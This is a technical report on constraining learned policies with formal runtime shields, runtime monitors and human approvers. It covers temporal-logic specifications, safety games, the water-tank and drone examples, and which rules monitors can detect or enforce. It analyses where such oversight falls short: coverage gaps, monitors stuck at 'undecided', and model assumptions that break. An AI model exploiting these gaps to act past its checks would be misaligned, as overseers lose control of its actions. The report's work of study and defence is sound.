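# Formal Runtime Shields and Human Approvers as Constraints on Learned Policies

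## Learned policies, shields and human approvers

A policy is a rule that picks an action from what a system observes. An engineer can write one by hand, as for a thermostat, but a learned policy, usually a neural network, comes from training. Even its developers cannot tell from the network's numbers what it will do in an unfamiliar situation. Learned policies steer robots, drones and cars, and in software agents they choose the next command to run or button to click. Some of the available actions are dangerous, so developers often add a check that can stop an action before it is carried out.

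One kind of gate is a shield, a program that removes or replaces unsafe actions before they take effect. Engineers compute it from a precise written rule, called the specification, and a simplified model of the environment. The other kind is a human approver, a person who either has to approve an action before it takes effect or watches and can block it or take over.

### A drone on a grid

Many learned policies come from reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error. The learner acts, observes what happens, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its policy to collect more reward over time. The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process (MDP). *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) defines an MDP by a set of states, a starting state, a set of actions, a function giving the probability of each next state after each action,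 and a function giving the reward for each step. "Markov" means that those probabilities depend only on the present state and action.

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a survey article in *Communications of the ACM*, illustrates this with a delivery drone flying over a city map divided into square cells. Each cell is a state, and the actions are north, east, south and west. A southwest wind makes the outcomes uncertain. If the drone flies north from cell 4A, it reaches 4B with probability p, and with probability 1 − p the wind carries it diagonally into 5B, where there is a building. The drone receives a reward for reaching its destination, a small penalty for each move and a larger penalty for a crash.

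The learner maximises the expected value of the return, which is the sum of future rewards r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third as much as an immediate one. On a small grid, the policy could be a table with one action per cell. A real drone has too many states for a table, so its policy is a neural network instead.

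### Why penalties do not prevent crashes

A penalty for crashing helps keep the drone off the buildings, but it doesn't rule crashes out. Suppose a delivery earns 100 points, a crash loses 100 and each move loses 1. A route through a gap between two buildings takes 8 moves with a 2% chance of crashing, and the way around takes 14 moves with no risk. Ignoring discounting, and counting all 8 moves even for flights that crash, the gap has an expected return of 0.98 × 100 − 0.02 × 100 − 8 = 88. The detour has 100 − 14 = 86. The best policy is to fly through the gap, and it remains the best until the risk passes 3%. Something similar happened in the survey's demonstration, where the wind had a 5% chance of displacing the drone at each cell. The learner without a shield settled on the shortest and narrowest path, despite the penalty for collisions.

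A crash penalty of 1,000 would reverse the ranking, at 70 against 86, but the learner still has to find out about the penalty. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) explain in *Trial without Error* that a model-free learner, which works from experience without a model of what its actions lead to, will avoid a catastrophic action only after it has tried that action, or a similar one, and been penalized for it. The drone would therefore have to crash for real at least once.

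A few crashes may not be enough to teach a learner to avoid them entirely. Saunders and colleagues tested this on the video game Pong by declaring the bottom of the screen a forbidden zone. At first a person blocked every attempt to enter it. Then they lifted the block and left only a penalty, set higher than anything the learner could win in a whole episode, so that entering could never be worthwhile. The learner mostly stayed out, but its violation rate levelled off above zero.

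To find the cause, they counted how often a learner tried to enter the zone while it was still blocked from doing so. Under normal training it made 0.012 attempts per episode. Removing the randomness from its choices did not lower the rate, which was 0.079. Switching off further learning cut the rate to 0.003, and doing both brought it to zero. They attributed the attempts to catastrophic forgetting. Once bad outcomes become rare, continued training overwrites what the learner knew about avoiding them, and it has to repeat the mistake to learn this again. These rates come from one game and 2017 algorithms, so they should not be applied to other systems, but the point about the first crash does not depend on them.

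A learner can reduce the risk of that first crash by making its mistakes in a simulator or by starting with imitation of a careful human. Saunders and colleagues thought neither method sufficient, because simulators reproduce human behaviour badly and later training can reintroduce dangerous actions into a policy that began safe. They were more hopeful about learners that build a model of the world, which might work out that an action is disastrous without trying it, as chemists avoid toxic compounds that no one has touched. All three methods make bad actions less likely, but they don't stop one that the policy has already chosen.

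### Rules about time

To compute a shield, engineers need an exact statement of what the policy may not do. Some rules are simple, such as "never crash", but many concern order and timing, and engineers write these in a temporal logic. They usually choose linear temporal logic, which describes a single run of the system as a sequence of moments and adds four operators to the ordinary "and", "or" and "not".

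| Operator | Reading | Example for the drone |
|---|---|---|
| G (always) | true now and at every later moment | G(not crashed): the drone never crashes |
| X (next) | true at the next moment | X(hovering): the drone hovers one step from now |
| F (eventually) | true now or at some later moment | F(delivered): the parcel arrives sooner or later |
| U (until) | the first condition holds up to the moment when the second comes true, and the second does come true | (high) U (over the pad): the drone keeps its height until it is over the landing pad |

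Alshiekh and colleagues combine the operators in the formula G(r or X g), which holds if, at every moment, either r is true now or g is true one step later. If r means "no gust warning" and g means "hovering", the formula is a flight rule requiring the drone to be hovering one step after any gust warning.

Rules of this kind fall into two classes that matter a great deal for any gate. A safety property requires that something bad never happens, and a liveness property requires that something good eventually does. Leslie Lamport described the pair in 1977. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, gave liveness its formal definition and set it beside one for safety. Treat a property P as the set of infinite runs that it allows:

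- P is a safety property if every run outside P has a finite opening stretch after which no continuation could bring the run back into P.
- P is a liveness property if every finite stretch has some continuation that puts the whole run in P.

A safety rule is always broken at an identifiable moment, and nothing that happens afterward can repair the violation. A liveness rule, such as one requiring a drone to eventually deliver a parcel, never has such a moment, because the drone may still deliver the parcel however long it has circled.

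"Deliver within 30 minutes" is a safety property, even though it sounds like a demand for something good, because a violation can be observed as soon as the 30 minutes have passed. Without the deadline, it becomes a liveness property. Many rules combine the two. For example, an "until" rule can require that the drone not descend early (safety) and that it eventually reach the pad (liveness). Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property.

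A gate can check only a finite stretch of behaviour, so it can catch a step that would break a safety rule but can't do the same for a liveness rule, which no single step breaks. For example, a shield that forced a slow drone towards its destination might be acting too early, since the policy might have got the drone there without help.

### Two gates in one loop

In plain reinforcement learning, the policy sends an action to the environment, which returns a new state and a reward. A gate, such as a shield or a human approver, intercepts the action before it reaches the environment.

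A shield can act before or after the policy chooses an action. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) defines both versions using a risk value for each action in each state, which is the probability that the action leads to a violation even if every later choice is as safe as possible. A pre-shield gives the policy a list of the actions whose risk is at or below a set threshold. A post-shield passes the chosen action through if its risk is acceptable and otherwise substitutes another, such as braking. The next section covers how engineers obtain these risk values from a temporal-logic rule.

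A human overseer can take the same position as a post-shield. In the scheme of Saunders and colleagues, the overseer sees the current state and the proposed action at every step. If the action looks catastrophic, the overseer replaces it with a safe one, and the learner receives a penalty. Alshiekh and colleagues likewise compared a shield to a teacher who gives advice only when absolutely necessary.

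Shields and human approvers differ in where their standard of judgement comes from. A shield applies a rule that someone wrote beforehand. Saunders and colleagues deliberately wrote no rule, and counted as catastrophic whatever the human overseer found unacceptable under any circumstances. They also trained a classifier to imitate the overseer's decisions and take over the job. Such a learned blocker is neither a shield nor a human approver, because it has no written specification and no person checks the actions.

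### Three roles for a person

"Human in the loop" covers several arrangements, which are easiest to tell apart by what happens when the person does nothing.

When a person must approve each action, the system proposes it and waits for a yes. When a person instead watches and can interrupt, as a safety driver does in a self-driving car, the action goes ahead unless they step in. In the third arrangement, the person answers only when the system asks and may otherwise see nothing, so whatever triggers the question also determines which actions the person reviews. According to Saunders and colleagues, a program that determines when to call the human must never miss a new kind of catastrophe, unless it blocks the action itself.

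Researchers have developed finer scales. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for grading the risk of AI agents that organisations build in-house, traces them back to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for remotely operating undersea vehicles. For software agents it adopts the five levels in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* by Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), who name each level after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. They use "approver" more narrowly than this report does, to mean someone whom the agent consults only in specified risky situations, which is the answering role. Approval of every action falls under their lowest level, where an agent may suggest steps but carries them out only after the user agrees.

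Feng and colleagues also argue that an agent's level of autonomy is a design decision separate from its capability, so a very capable agent can still be required to ask before every step. Users also change the level in practice. According to Anthropic's figures for its coding agent Claude Code, reproduced on CFA UK's *Technology and Innovation Community* page, new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users do so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupt more often, so they appear to be monitoring the agent instead of approving each step. On the most complex tasks, the agent stops to ask for clarification more than twice as often as people interrupt it.

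### Questions for comparing the gates

The first point of comparison is coverage, meaning which dangerous actions a shield or human approver blocks and how many harmless ones it also stops. A shield covers only what its specification names. It can keep a drone out of every state marked "collision", but *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* notes that it cannot ensure that a vision system has correctly recognised an object. A person can object to a danger that no one specified, but only if they recognise it in time. Some accidents become unavoidable long before they happen. A car heading for a cliff, for example, has to brake well short of the edge. Alshiekh and colleagues regard this planning ahead as the true power of computing a shield. Saunders and colleagues restricted their experiments to catastrophes that a last-moment correction could avert, so their results provide little evidence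 about whether a human would have caught those that require earlier action.

Shields and human approvers both depend on assumptions. A shield depends mainly on its model of the environment. The model can be coarse and incomplete if it errs on the side of caution, but the shield gives no protection where the model wrongly treats a state as harmless. Human approval depends on the approver paying attention, understanding what they see and having the means to act on it. Nobody can prove these assumptions about the approver in advance, but experiments can measure how often they hold.

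Shields can work much faster than human approvers. Pranger and Könighofer's software calculates all its risk values once, before training, and then only looks them up. Saunders and colleagues assumed that a person needs at least 0.1 seconds to judge one observation, and their overseers averaged 0.8 seconds on Pong, with the game slowed down for them. This kind of human oversight can't be used for tasks that are inherently fast.

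Cost falls in different places. A shield takes expert labour at the start. Pranger and Könighofer report that shielding has seen few applications in reinforcement learning research, partly because building the model requires skills that most practitioners lack. Their software removes much of the other engineering work, and the model remains. Human oversight costs labour for as long as it runs. Saunders and colleagues estimate the hours needed to train a learned blocker as

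C = t × ρ × N,

where t is the time per judgement, N is the number of catastrophe examples that the blocker needs, and ρ is the number of observations the overseer must sit through for each example. Pong needed 120 examples at one per 166 observations, or about four hours of watching. A learner that already avoided the forbidden zone would have produced roughly one example per 100,000 observations, and the same job would have taken 110 days. The better the policy behaves, the more expensive it becomes to collect examples of its failures.

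A policy that trains behind a gate gathers different experience from one that trains without it, which can help or hinder learning. In one of the survey's drone demonstrations, a second aircraft tried to collide with the first. The shielded learner never crashed, and it mastered the delivery in a fraction of the time the unshielded one needed. In the windy city demonstration, a shield that tolerated no risk made the drone take a longer route and earn a lower final reward than it did with shields that accepted a 3% or 5% risk.

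## How a shield is built from a temporal-logic rule

Alshiekh and colleagues use a hot-water tank to explain how to build a shield. The tank holds up to 100 litres. Between 1 and 2 litres flow in each second, but only while the inflow valve is open. Between 0 and 1 litres flow out each second, whether the valve is open or closed. A heater keeps the water warm, and its energy use depends on the water level in a way that nobody knows in advance, so a policy has to learn by trial and error how to run the tank with little energy. The shield only has to keep the tank from overflowing or running dry, and limit wear on the valve by making it stay in each new position for at least three seconds.

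### From a formula to a game

The specification consists of four formulas, all of which have to hold:

1. G(level > 0)
2. G(level < 100)
3. G((open and X close) → (XX close and XXX close))
4. G((close and X open) → (XX open and XXX open))

The arrow stands for "if … then", and each X moves one second ahead. Under formula 3, if a valve is open now and closed one second from now, it must still be closed two and three seconds from now, for three seconds in all. Formula 4 is the same rule for opening. All four formulas are safety properties.

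Existing algorithms can translate such formulas into a safety automaton, a machine that reads a run one moment at a time and moves between a finite number of states. Each state records only the past information needed to check the rules. For the tank, this is the valve's position and whether it has been there for one second, two seconds, or at least three. If the valve switches too early or the water level leaves its limits, the automaton enters an error state. A run satisfies the specification exactly when the automaton never enters that state.

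On its own, this automaton could only register an overflow as it happened. To act earlier, the shield needs the environment model, a second automaton that describes how the water level can change. Net of outflow, the level rises by 0 to 2 litres a second when the valve is open and falls by 0 to 1 litre a second when it is closed. The model omits the heater and its energy use, which are irrelevant to the rules, and contains no probabilities. It must be conservative, meaning that it includes everything the real tank can do, although it may include more.

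A program then combines the two automata into a single graph, called their product. Each state of the product pairs a state of the specification automaton with a state of the model, such as "closed for three seconds or more, level 50". The tank's product has 602 states, counting all violations of the specification as one state and all departures from the model as another.

This graph defines a two-player game. In each round, the environment picks any change in the water that the model permits, and the system responds by choosing a valve setting. The system wins if play never reaches a violation. Computer scientists call this a safety game. Treating the water as an opponent covers the worst case, because a strategy that wins the game prevents violations under every sequence of flows the model permits.

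### Working backwards from failure

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes how a program solves the game by working backwards from the violations. The program starts with a set of dangerous states that contains only the violations. It then repeatedly adds every state from which the environment can force play into the set, whatever the system does, until there are none left to add. The remaining states form the winning region, from which the system can stay safe forever. The computation takes time proportional to the size of the graph.

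For the tank, a reader can follow the procedure by hand if levels are in whole litres. Suppose the valve opened recently and must stay open for one more second. A level of 98 litres is then dangerous, because it can rise by 2 litres and reach 100 before the valve may close. If the valve must stay open for two more seconds, the danger begins at 96 litres, because the level can reach 98 with one second left.

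So the valve must not open at 94 litres. One second after opening, the level could be 96 with two seconds left before the valve can close, which is a dangerous state. Opening at 93 litres is safe, because in the worst case the level climbs to 95, 97 and then 99, when the valve can close. Having the valve closed at 94 litres is also safe, because it can stay closed, so the shield only has to block opening it.

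The lower limit works the same way. Once the valve closes, it stays closed for three seconds, and the tank can lose 3 litres in that time. A tank at 3 litres could run empty, while a tank at 4 would still have 1 litre left, so an open valve has to stay open until the level reaches 4 litres. A closed valve that is free to move has to open at 1 litre, because another second without inflow could empty the tank. Alshiekh and colleagues report the same limits of 93 and 4 litres for their shield, although neither number appears in the specification.

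The resulting table for a valve that has held its position for at least three seconds is short:

| Valve now | Level (litres) | Allowed next setting |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | 1 | open |
| Closed | 2 to 93 | open or closed |
| Closed | 94 to 99 | closed |
| Open | 1 to 3 | open |
| Open | 4 to 97 | open or closed |
| Open | 98 to 99 | closed |

The setting cannot change until the three seconds are up. At most water levels, the policy is otherwise free to look for the cheapest way to heat the water.

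### Pre-shields and post-shields

Engineers can use this table as either a pre-shield or a post-shield. Both allow an action if it leads to a state in the winning region, rather than if its risk is below a threshold. With the valve closed at 95 litres, a pre-shield would offer the policy only "closed". A post-shield would let the policy propose "open" but send "closed" to the tank.

A pre-shield leaves the final decision with the policy, but it requires a learning algorithm that accepts a list of forbidden actions, as versions of several common algorithms do. A post-shield works with any algorithm, and also with a policy that has already finished training. Its designer must decide which action to substitute. This is trivial for a valve with two positions, but not for a robot with many possible speeds and steering angles. Alshiekh and colleagues suggest that the policy submit a ranking, from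 which the shield takes the first safe action. In *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications*, Corsi, Mallik and colleagues (2025) substitute the safe command numerically closest to the original, but note that selecting the best replacement is still an open problem. Any safe substitute preserves the guarantee, but a poor one can slow the task or the learning.

A pre-shield can also restrict a person's choices, which reverses the arrangement in which a person checks the machine's. *Shield synthesis* (Könighofer, Alshiekh and colleagues, 2017) applies one to a human operator who plans missions for an uncrewed aircraft. The operator chooses from a list of safe options, and the shield must include simple explanations of why it removed the others.

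### What the proofs establish

Alshiekh and colleagues prove correctness and minimal interference for their shields. Correctness means that every run the policy, shield and environment can produce together satisfies the specification, and that the shield always leaves the policy at least one action.

The proof is by induction. Suppose the tank starts in the winning region. Whatever the environment does next, at least one action leads to another state in the region, because otherwise the backward computation would have marked the present state as dangerous. The shield permits only such actions, so the next state is also in the region, and the same reasoning applies there. Since the region contains no violations, none ever occurs. The proof does not depend on how the policy chooses actions, so it holds for a well-trained network and for one that picks actions at random. If the tank starts outside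 the region, no shield can give this guarantee.

Minimal interference means that the shield blocks an action only when it has to. A blocked action leads out of the winning region, so the environment could then force a violation within a finite number of steps, using only moves that the model permits. Alshiekh and colleagues construct a second environment that fits both the model and everything observed so far, and in which every permitted move has some chance of happening. In that environment, the blocked action would carry some risk of a violation, whatever the policy did afterwards. A shield that allowed the action could therefore not guarantee safety in every environment that fits the model.

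The shield's interference is minimal only relative to the model used to compute it. Suppose the real tank always loses at least half a litre a second. The level could then rise by at most 4.5 litres in three seconds, so opening the valve at 94 litres would be harmless, but a shield computed from the original model would still forbid it. A coarse model is easier to write and can still produce a safe shield, but it leaves the policy fewer actions to choose from.

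Correctness also depends on the real environment behaving as the model allows. If a fault in the supply sent 3 litres a second into the tank, the level could rise by 9 litres before the valve could close, and opening at 93 would no longer be safe. In the game, any departure from the model counts by convention as a win for the system. Otherwise, the environment could win from any state by breaking the model's rules, and there would be no winning region to compute.

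After such a departure, play enters what Alshiekh and colleagues call the paradise state, because the system wins from there no matter what it does. The name is misleading for the real tank. Every action in the paradise state counts as winning, so a shield built exactly this way blocks nothing from then on. The proof doesn't cover this situation, and engineers have to add their own fallback. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* suggests either taking a fixed action, such as braking or landing, or permitting only the least risky action available.

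### Origins in hardware and control engineering

Shields began as a way to protect computer hardware. *Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) addressed the problem that complex chip designs are often too large to prove correct. Generating a correct design automatically is even harder, because it requires a complete specification of what the chip should do. The paper proposed leaving the design as it is and attaching a small component that enforces only a few critical rules.

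Bloem and colleagues' main example is a traffic light controller at the crossing of a highway and a farm road. The two roads may never both have green, both must have red when an emergency vehicle approaches, and green may not switch directly from one road to the other. To test the shield, they planted a bug in a controller so that, on rare occasions, it switched green directly from the farm road to the highway. The shield changed that one output to red for both roads and let the controller's next output through.

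Unlike the tank's shield, the hardware shield had to return control within a fixed number of steps, k, after correcting an error. If a controller wrongly turns both lights green, either of two legal outputs might have been intended, and whether the next output counts as an error can depend on which. Bloem and colleagues have the shield track all the possibilities at once and count a second error only if the next output fits none of them, an approach they describe as "innocent until proved guilty".

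This generosity is expensive, because the program has to consider sets of states as well as single ones, and the number of sets grows exponentially. The time bound they prove is

O(k² · 2^(2|R|) · |V|⁴ · |R|²),

where |R| is the number of states in the automaton for the rules to be enforced and |V| is the number for rules that the design is already known to satisfy. In tests on a bus arbiter, a circuit that decides which component may use a shared connection, a specification with 3 states took 0.1 seconds and one with 18 states took about four minutes. Three of the nine specifications produced no shield within an hour, although the largest had only 23 states. Some specifications have no shield of this kind for any k, and Könighofer and colleagues later introduced a version that hands back control as soon as the design's own behaviour allows.

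Control engineers had worked on a similar problem much earlier. In 1987, Ramadge and Wonham, in *Supervisory Control of a Class of Discrete Event Processes*, studied processes that generate sequences of events, such as machines starting, finishing or breaking down. A supervisor can prevent some of these events but not others. An engineer specifies which sequences are legal, and the supervisor must keep the process within them. Ramadge and Wonham reduced the problem of finding such a supervisor to finding the largest set of legal sequences that no unpreventable event can lead out of.

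This closely parallels the tank example. The flows of water are the events that nobody can prevent, and taking the largest possible set corresponds to minimal interference. A supervisor can forbid events but not cause them, so it resembles a pre-shield more than a post-shield. Control engineers and computer scientists developed these methods largely separately, and *Supervisory control and reactive synthesis* (Ehlers, Lafortune and colleagues, 2017) sets out a formal connection between them. Ehlers also helped create the water-tank shield.

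### Computing cost and scale

Shields for learned policies take less computation to build than the 2015 hardware shields, because they place no limit on how long a correction may last and don't need to infer the policy's intended behavior. Alshiekh and colleagues computed the tank's shield in less than a second. Their shields for two grid worlds and a simulated car took between 0.6 and 2 seconds.

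These were small problems. Solving a game takes time proportional to the size of its graph, but the graph grows very quickly as the model becomes more detailed. Ten features with ten possible values each give ten billion combinations. Engineers therefore leave out everything that doesn't affect safety, as the tank's model leaves out the heater.

Published accounts seem to conflict on how large a state space shield construction can handle. The survey *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* says the best methods handle environments with billions of states, but Pranger and Könighofer wrote in 2026 that their own software is restricted to small state spaces. The survey cites the same work for the billions figure and for pruning, so the most likely explanation is that the figure refers to full environments and the shields are built from much smaller, pruned models.

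Pranger and Könighofer's software, a Python library called Tempestpy, shows what building a shield involves today. The user supplies a model in PRISM, a language for describing probabilistic systems, along with a safety property and the highest acceptable risk. The library then computes the risk of each action with a probabilistic version of the backward computation:

risk(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · m(s′),

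where the sum runs over all possible next states s′, P is the probability of reaching each one, and m(s′) is the lowest probability of a violation that any later behaviour could achieve from there. Setting the acceptable risk to zero and treating the environment as an opponent gives an absolute shield like the tank's.

The user also has to write a translation function, which matches each observation to a state of the model, for example by rounding a robot's position to the nearest grid cell. The only exception is a family of small grid worlds with slippery floors and pursuing opponents, for which the software generates the PRISM model automatically and needs no translation function.

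Tempestpy is restricted to small models because it stores every state individually. Pranger and Könighofer plan to add symbolic methods, which use compact logical formulas to represent large sets of states. These methods are well established, and Bloem and colleagues used them for part of their computation in 2015. How much they help depends on how regular the problem is.

### Rules that change while the system runs

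A shield computed in advance fits one specification, but a robot exploring an unfamiliar building discovers obstacles as it goes, and each discovery changes the rule about where it may drive. Preparing a shield for every possible arrangement of obstacles is impractical because there are too many. Corsi and colleagues divided the area around a simulated robot into 400 cells, each of which might contain an obstacle, giving 2⁴⁰⁰ arrangements. The robot could instead compute a new shield from scratch at every step, but that takes too long.

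To build their dynamic shield, a program computes 400 simple shields before the robot sets off, each for a single blocked cell. When the robot detects obstacles, the program takes the shields for the occupied cells and keeps only the actions that all of them allow. This can leave states with no allowed action, for example when one shield permits only a left turn and another only a right turn. The program removes these states, and then any states from which the robot could not avoid them, using the same kind of backward computation as for the tank. Corsi and colleagues prove that the combined shield is as permissive as one computed from scratch on the same grid.

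Preparation took about 3 minutes with the coarsest grid and 19 minutes with the finest. Adapting the shield then took between a fraction of a second and a few seconds per step on average, up to five times faster than rebuilding it from scratch. But the simulation modelled a robot that takes a control step every 0.1 seconds, so an adaptation lasting a second or more would be too slow for a real robot running at that rate.

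Obstacles beyond the range of the robot's sensors need to be handled separately. Corsi and colleagues have the shield treat everything out of range as blocked, and they keep the old shield in force until a new one covers the robot's current position. They prove that the robot never collides and never runs out of safe actions, provided the obstacles don't move. The robot still got stuck in some simulations, which the guarantee does not rule out because it covers only safety, and reaching the destination is a liveness property.

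### The cost of checking every action

Using a shield stored as a finished table takes little more than a lookup. Some shields for continuous inputs, such as distances measured by a sensor, instead have to evaluate logical formulas at every step. Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much computing time this adds in two simulated navigation tasks. In the simpler task, computing the shield took less than 3 seconds, but consulting it at every step multiplied the computing time for an episode by 31 to 40. The shield replaced only 5% to 11% of the policy's actions in that task. In the second task, where a robot had to find its way without a map, consulting the shield multiplied the computing time by 4 to 5.

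To avoid the unnecessary checks, Corsi and colleagues analysed each trained network in advance and switched the shield off in regions of the input space where they could prove that the network always chose a safe action. In the simpler task, the proofs took between 1.4 and 2.3 hours per policy and reduced the slowdown to a factor of 13 to 22. In the second task, the slowdown was a factor of 1.5 to 3.6, but they skipped the proofs to save time and relied on statistical estimates of which regions were safe, so these results lack the full guarantee.

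The same analysis gave a reason not to remove the shield altogether. The five best policies in the simpler task each completed 100 random trials without a collision, but the verification software still found inputs on which each network would choose an unsafe action.

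## What a monitor can detect and what it can enforce

Engineers can't build a shield without a model of the environment, and for many systems nobody has one. A runtime monitor needs only the specification. It is a program that observes a running system and reports whether the system has kept or broken a rule, but doesn't intervene. It can't always determine which, because a temporal-logic formula describes an entire run and the monitor has observed only part of it.

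### Three verdicts

In 2011, Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, described monitors for linear temporal logic that choose between three verdicts after each step:

- true, if every possible continuation of the run satisfies the formula;
- false, if no continuation satisfies it;
- undecided, in all other cases.

A monitor that could only report "true" or "false" would be misleading. For example, a rule might require a drone to keep its height until it is over the landing pad. If the drone descends early, it has broken the rule for good. If it reaches the pad at the right height, it has satisfied the rule for good and the monitor can switch off. Before either happens, both verdicts would be wrong.

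The table's example is a delivery robot with three rules. It must never enter a forbidden zone, G(not zone); it must eventually reach the goal, F(goal); and it must keep recharging, GF(recharge), meaning that at every moment there is still a recharge to come.

| Step | What the robot does | Never enter the zone | Reach the goal eventually | Recharge again and again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | drives off | undecided | undecided | undecided |
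| 2 | recharges | undecided | undecided | undecided |
| 3 | reaches the goal | undecided | true | undecided |
| 4 | enters the zone | false | true | undecided |
| 5 | recharges | false | true | undecided |

The zone rule can never get the verdict "true", because the robot might still enter the zone later, and the goal rule can never get "false". The recharging rule can never get either verdict. A robot that has recharged a hundred times might never do so again, which would break the rule, and one that has not recharged for a year might start tomorrow and keep recharging forever, which would satisfy it. Bauer and colleagues call a stretch of behaviour "ugly" if no continuation of it can lead to a verdict. For the recharging rule, this includes even the empty stretch before the robot moves.

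Such rules are common. Bauer and colleagues ran their monitor generator on a public collection of specifications from real projects, and 43 of the 97 usable formulas produced a monitor that could only report "undecided".

The generator builds a monitor by translating the formula and its negation into automata and marking as dead ends the states from which no infinite run can succeed. The monitor feeds the observed steps to both automata. If the formula's automaton has only dead ends left, the verdict is false. If the negation's automaton has only dead ends left, the verdict is true. In the worst case, the monitor's size grows doubly exponentially with the formula's length, but for the 54 formulas that allowed a verdict, the number of states was roughly equal to the formula's length.

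*What can you Verify and Enforce at Runtime?* (Falcone, Fernandez and Mounier, 2011) uses a scheme that splits "undecided" into two provisional verdicts, "currently true" and "currently false", according to whether the run would satisfy the rule if it stopped now. If the rule is that the robot must eventually recharge after every low-battery warning, the verdict is "currently false" when the robot has not yet recharged after a warning and "currently true" the rest of the time.

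### Halting, holding back and inserting

Some monitors can also act on what they observe. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) works out what a mechanism can enforce if it can only watch a program's steps and halt the program before a forbidden one. One of its examples is a rule that a program may not send messages after it has read a file. An automaton with two states, "no file read" and "file read", can enforce this rule by halting the program the first time it tries to send a message in the second state.

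In Schneider's argument, the mechanism can't predict what the program will do next. If the run so far breaks the rule, the mechanism must halt it, even if later steps could repair the violation, because the program might stop before taking them. The mechanism must also reject every bad run after a finite number of steps. Only safety properties meet both conditions, so halting cannot enforce anything else.

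A monitor that can only halt a program cannot enforce every safety property. Suppose no user may wait more than ten seconds for a file. Halting the program doesn't prevent a violation, because time keeps passing. If the limit is ten program steps instead, halting works, since a halted program takes no more steps.

A monitor with more ways to intervene can enforce more policies. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005), in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, studied edit automata, which can suppress a program's actions and insert others. Their main technique is to hold back the program's actions while simulating their effects, then release them all once the sequence is legal. Database transactions are similar in that either every step takes effect or none does.

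Ligatti and colleagues prove that this works for renewal properties. An infinite run satisfies a renewal property exactly when infinitely many of its finite prefixes do, so on a valid run the monitor always reaches another point at which it can release the actions it has held back. The rule that a program must eventually close every file it opens is not a renewal property. A program could close every file but always open the next one before closing the previous one. Some file would then always be open, and the monitor would hold back the program's actions forever.

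According to Falcone and colleagues, the enforceable rules are the "response" properties, which include every rule that requires something to happen again and again. They count a rule as enforceable if every infinite run that breaks it has a longest legal opening stretch, which the monitor can release before withholding the rest. The rule "from some point on, stay in the dock forever" fails this test. If a robot keeps leaving the dock and coming back, each return could be the final one, so the monitor would release the actions each time and let through the entire infinite run, which breaks the rule.

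| Rule | Possible final verdicts | Can halting enforce it? | Can holding back and releasing enforce it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never enter the zone | false | yes | yes |
| Reach the goal eventually | true | no | yes, if doing nothing is acceptable |
| Recharge again and again | none | no | yes |
| From some point on, stay in the dock | none | no | no |

Detection and enforcement are therefore separate questions. A monitor can enforce the recharging rule by holding actions back, although it will never reach a verdict on the rule. Conversely, if the robot could also satisfy the last rule in the table by sounding an alarm once, a monitor could report "true" after the alarm but still couldn't enforce the rule.

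### Why a moving body needs foresight

These results assume that a monitor can delay actions. Ligatti and colleagues point out that a monitor can't simulate sending an email and hold back the real one until a reply arrives, because no reply will come until the email is sent. Actions whose effect depends on their timing raise the same problem, and these include almost everything a robot does. For example, if a monitor held back every movement until the robot recharged, the robot could never reach the charger.

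Halting is no better. In Schneider's model the run ends when the program halts, but a moving robot keeps moving. At speed v with braking deceleration a, it travels another v²/2a before it stops, which is 2 metres at 2 m/s and 1 m/s². Suppose the rule is to stay more than 2 metres from people. If the monitor brakes when the robot is 2.1 metres from someone standing still, the robot stops 10 centimetres from them. To obey the rule, it had to start braking while it was still more than 4 metres away.

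A better monitor of the same type wouldn't solve this. The monitors of Bauer and colleagues already report a violation as early as the formula allows, which is when every conceivable continuation would violate it. The formula contains no physics, so a robot stopping instantly from full speed is a conceivable continuation, and at 2.1 metres the verdict is still "undecided". A shield can rule that continuation out because it has a model of how the robot moves, so it can intervene while there is still room to brake.

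The difference also matters when several gates work together. Schneider shows that two halting mechanisms run in tandem enforce both rules. They can't conflict because halting is always available, whereas the single-obstacle shields of Corsi and colleagues could.

### Measuring how nearly a rule was broken

For physical systems, engineers often use signal temporal logic (STL), which describes measured quantities such as distance or speed. Its basic statements are comparisons, such as "distance > 2 m", and its operators have time windows. G[a,b] means that a condition holds throughout the period from a to b time units from now, and F[a,b] means that it holds at least once in that period.

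Because the statements are about numbers, engineers can also calculate a robustness score, which measures by how much a run satisfied or broke a rule. A positive score means the run satisfied the rule, and a negative score means it broke the rule. The score for "distance > 2 m" at one moment is the distance in metres minus 2. "Always" takes the lowest score in its window, and "eventually" takes the highest. "And" takes the lower of two scores, "or" takes the higher, and "not" reverses the sign.

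Suppose a robot must always stay more than 2 metres from a person, and its sensor measures distances of 5, 3.2 and 2.4 metres. The scores at those three moments are 3, 1.2 and 0.4 metres, and the run's score is the lowest of them, 0.4 metres. The robot would still have kept the rule at those moments if each measurement had been off by up to 0.3 metres.

The score is 0.4 both for a robot closing in on a person, at distances of 5, 3.2 and 2.4, and for one moving away, at 2.4, 3.2 and 5. It therefore does not replace a shield's look-ahead.

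### Deadlines in place of "eventually"

Time windows avoid the problem with "eventually". The rule "recharge again and again" becomes "recharge at least once in every 90 steps", which is a safety property, like the 30-minute limit on deliveries. The engineer has to choose the number, and a window that is too short will reject runs that the original rule allowed.

Some methods don't need a deadline. According to *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a shield can ensure that a drone eventually reaches its destination just by keeping it out of states that make this impossible, such as having an empty battery far from the destination. This only works under certain assumptions about the learner, for example that it tries every permitted action from time to time and so eventually finds the way. Another approach assigns penalties to violations and interventions, and the shield compares them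 to determine when to intervene.

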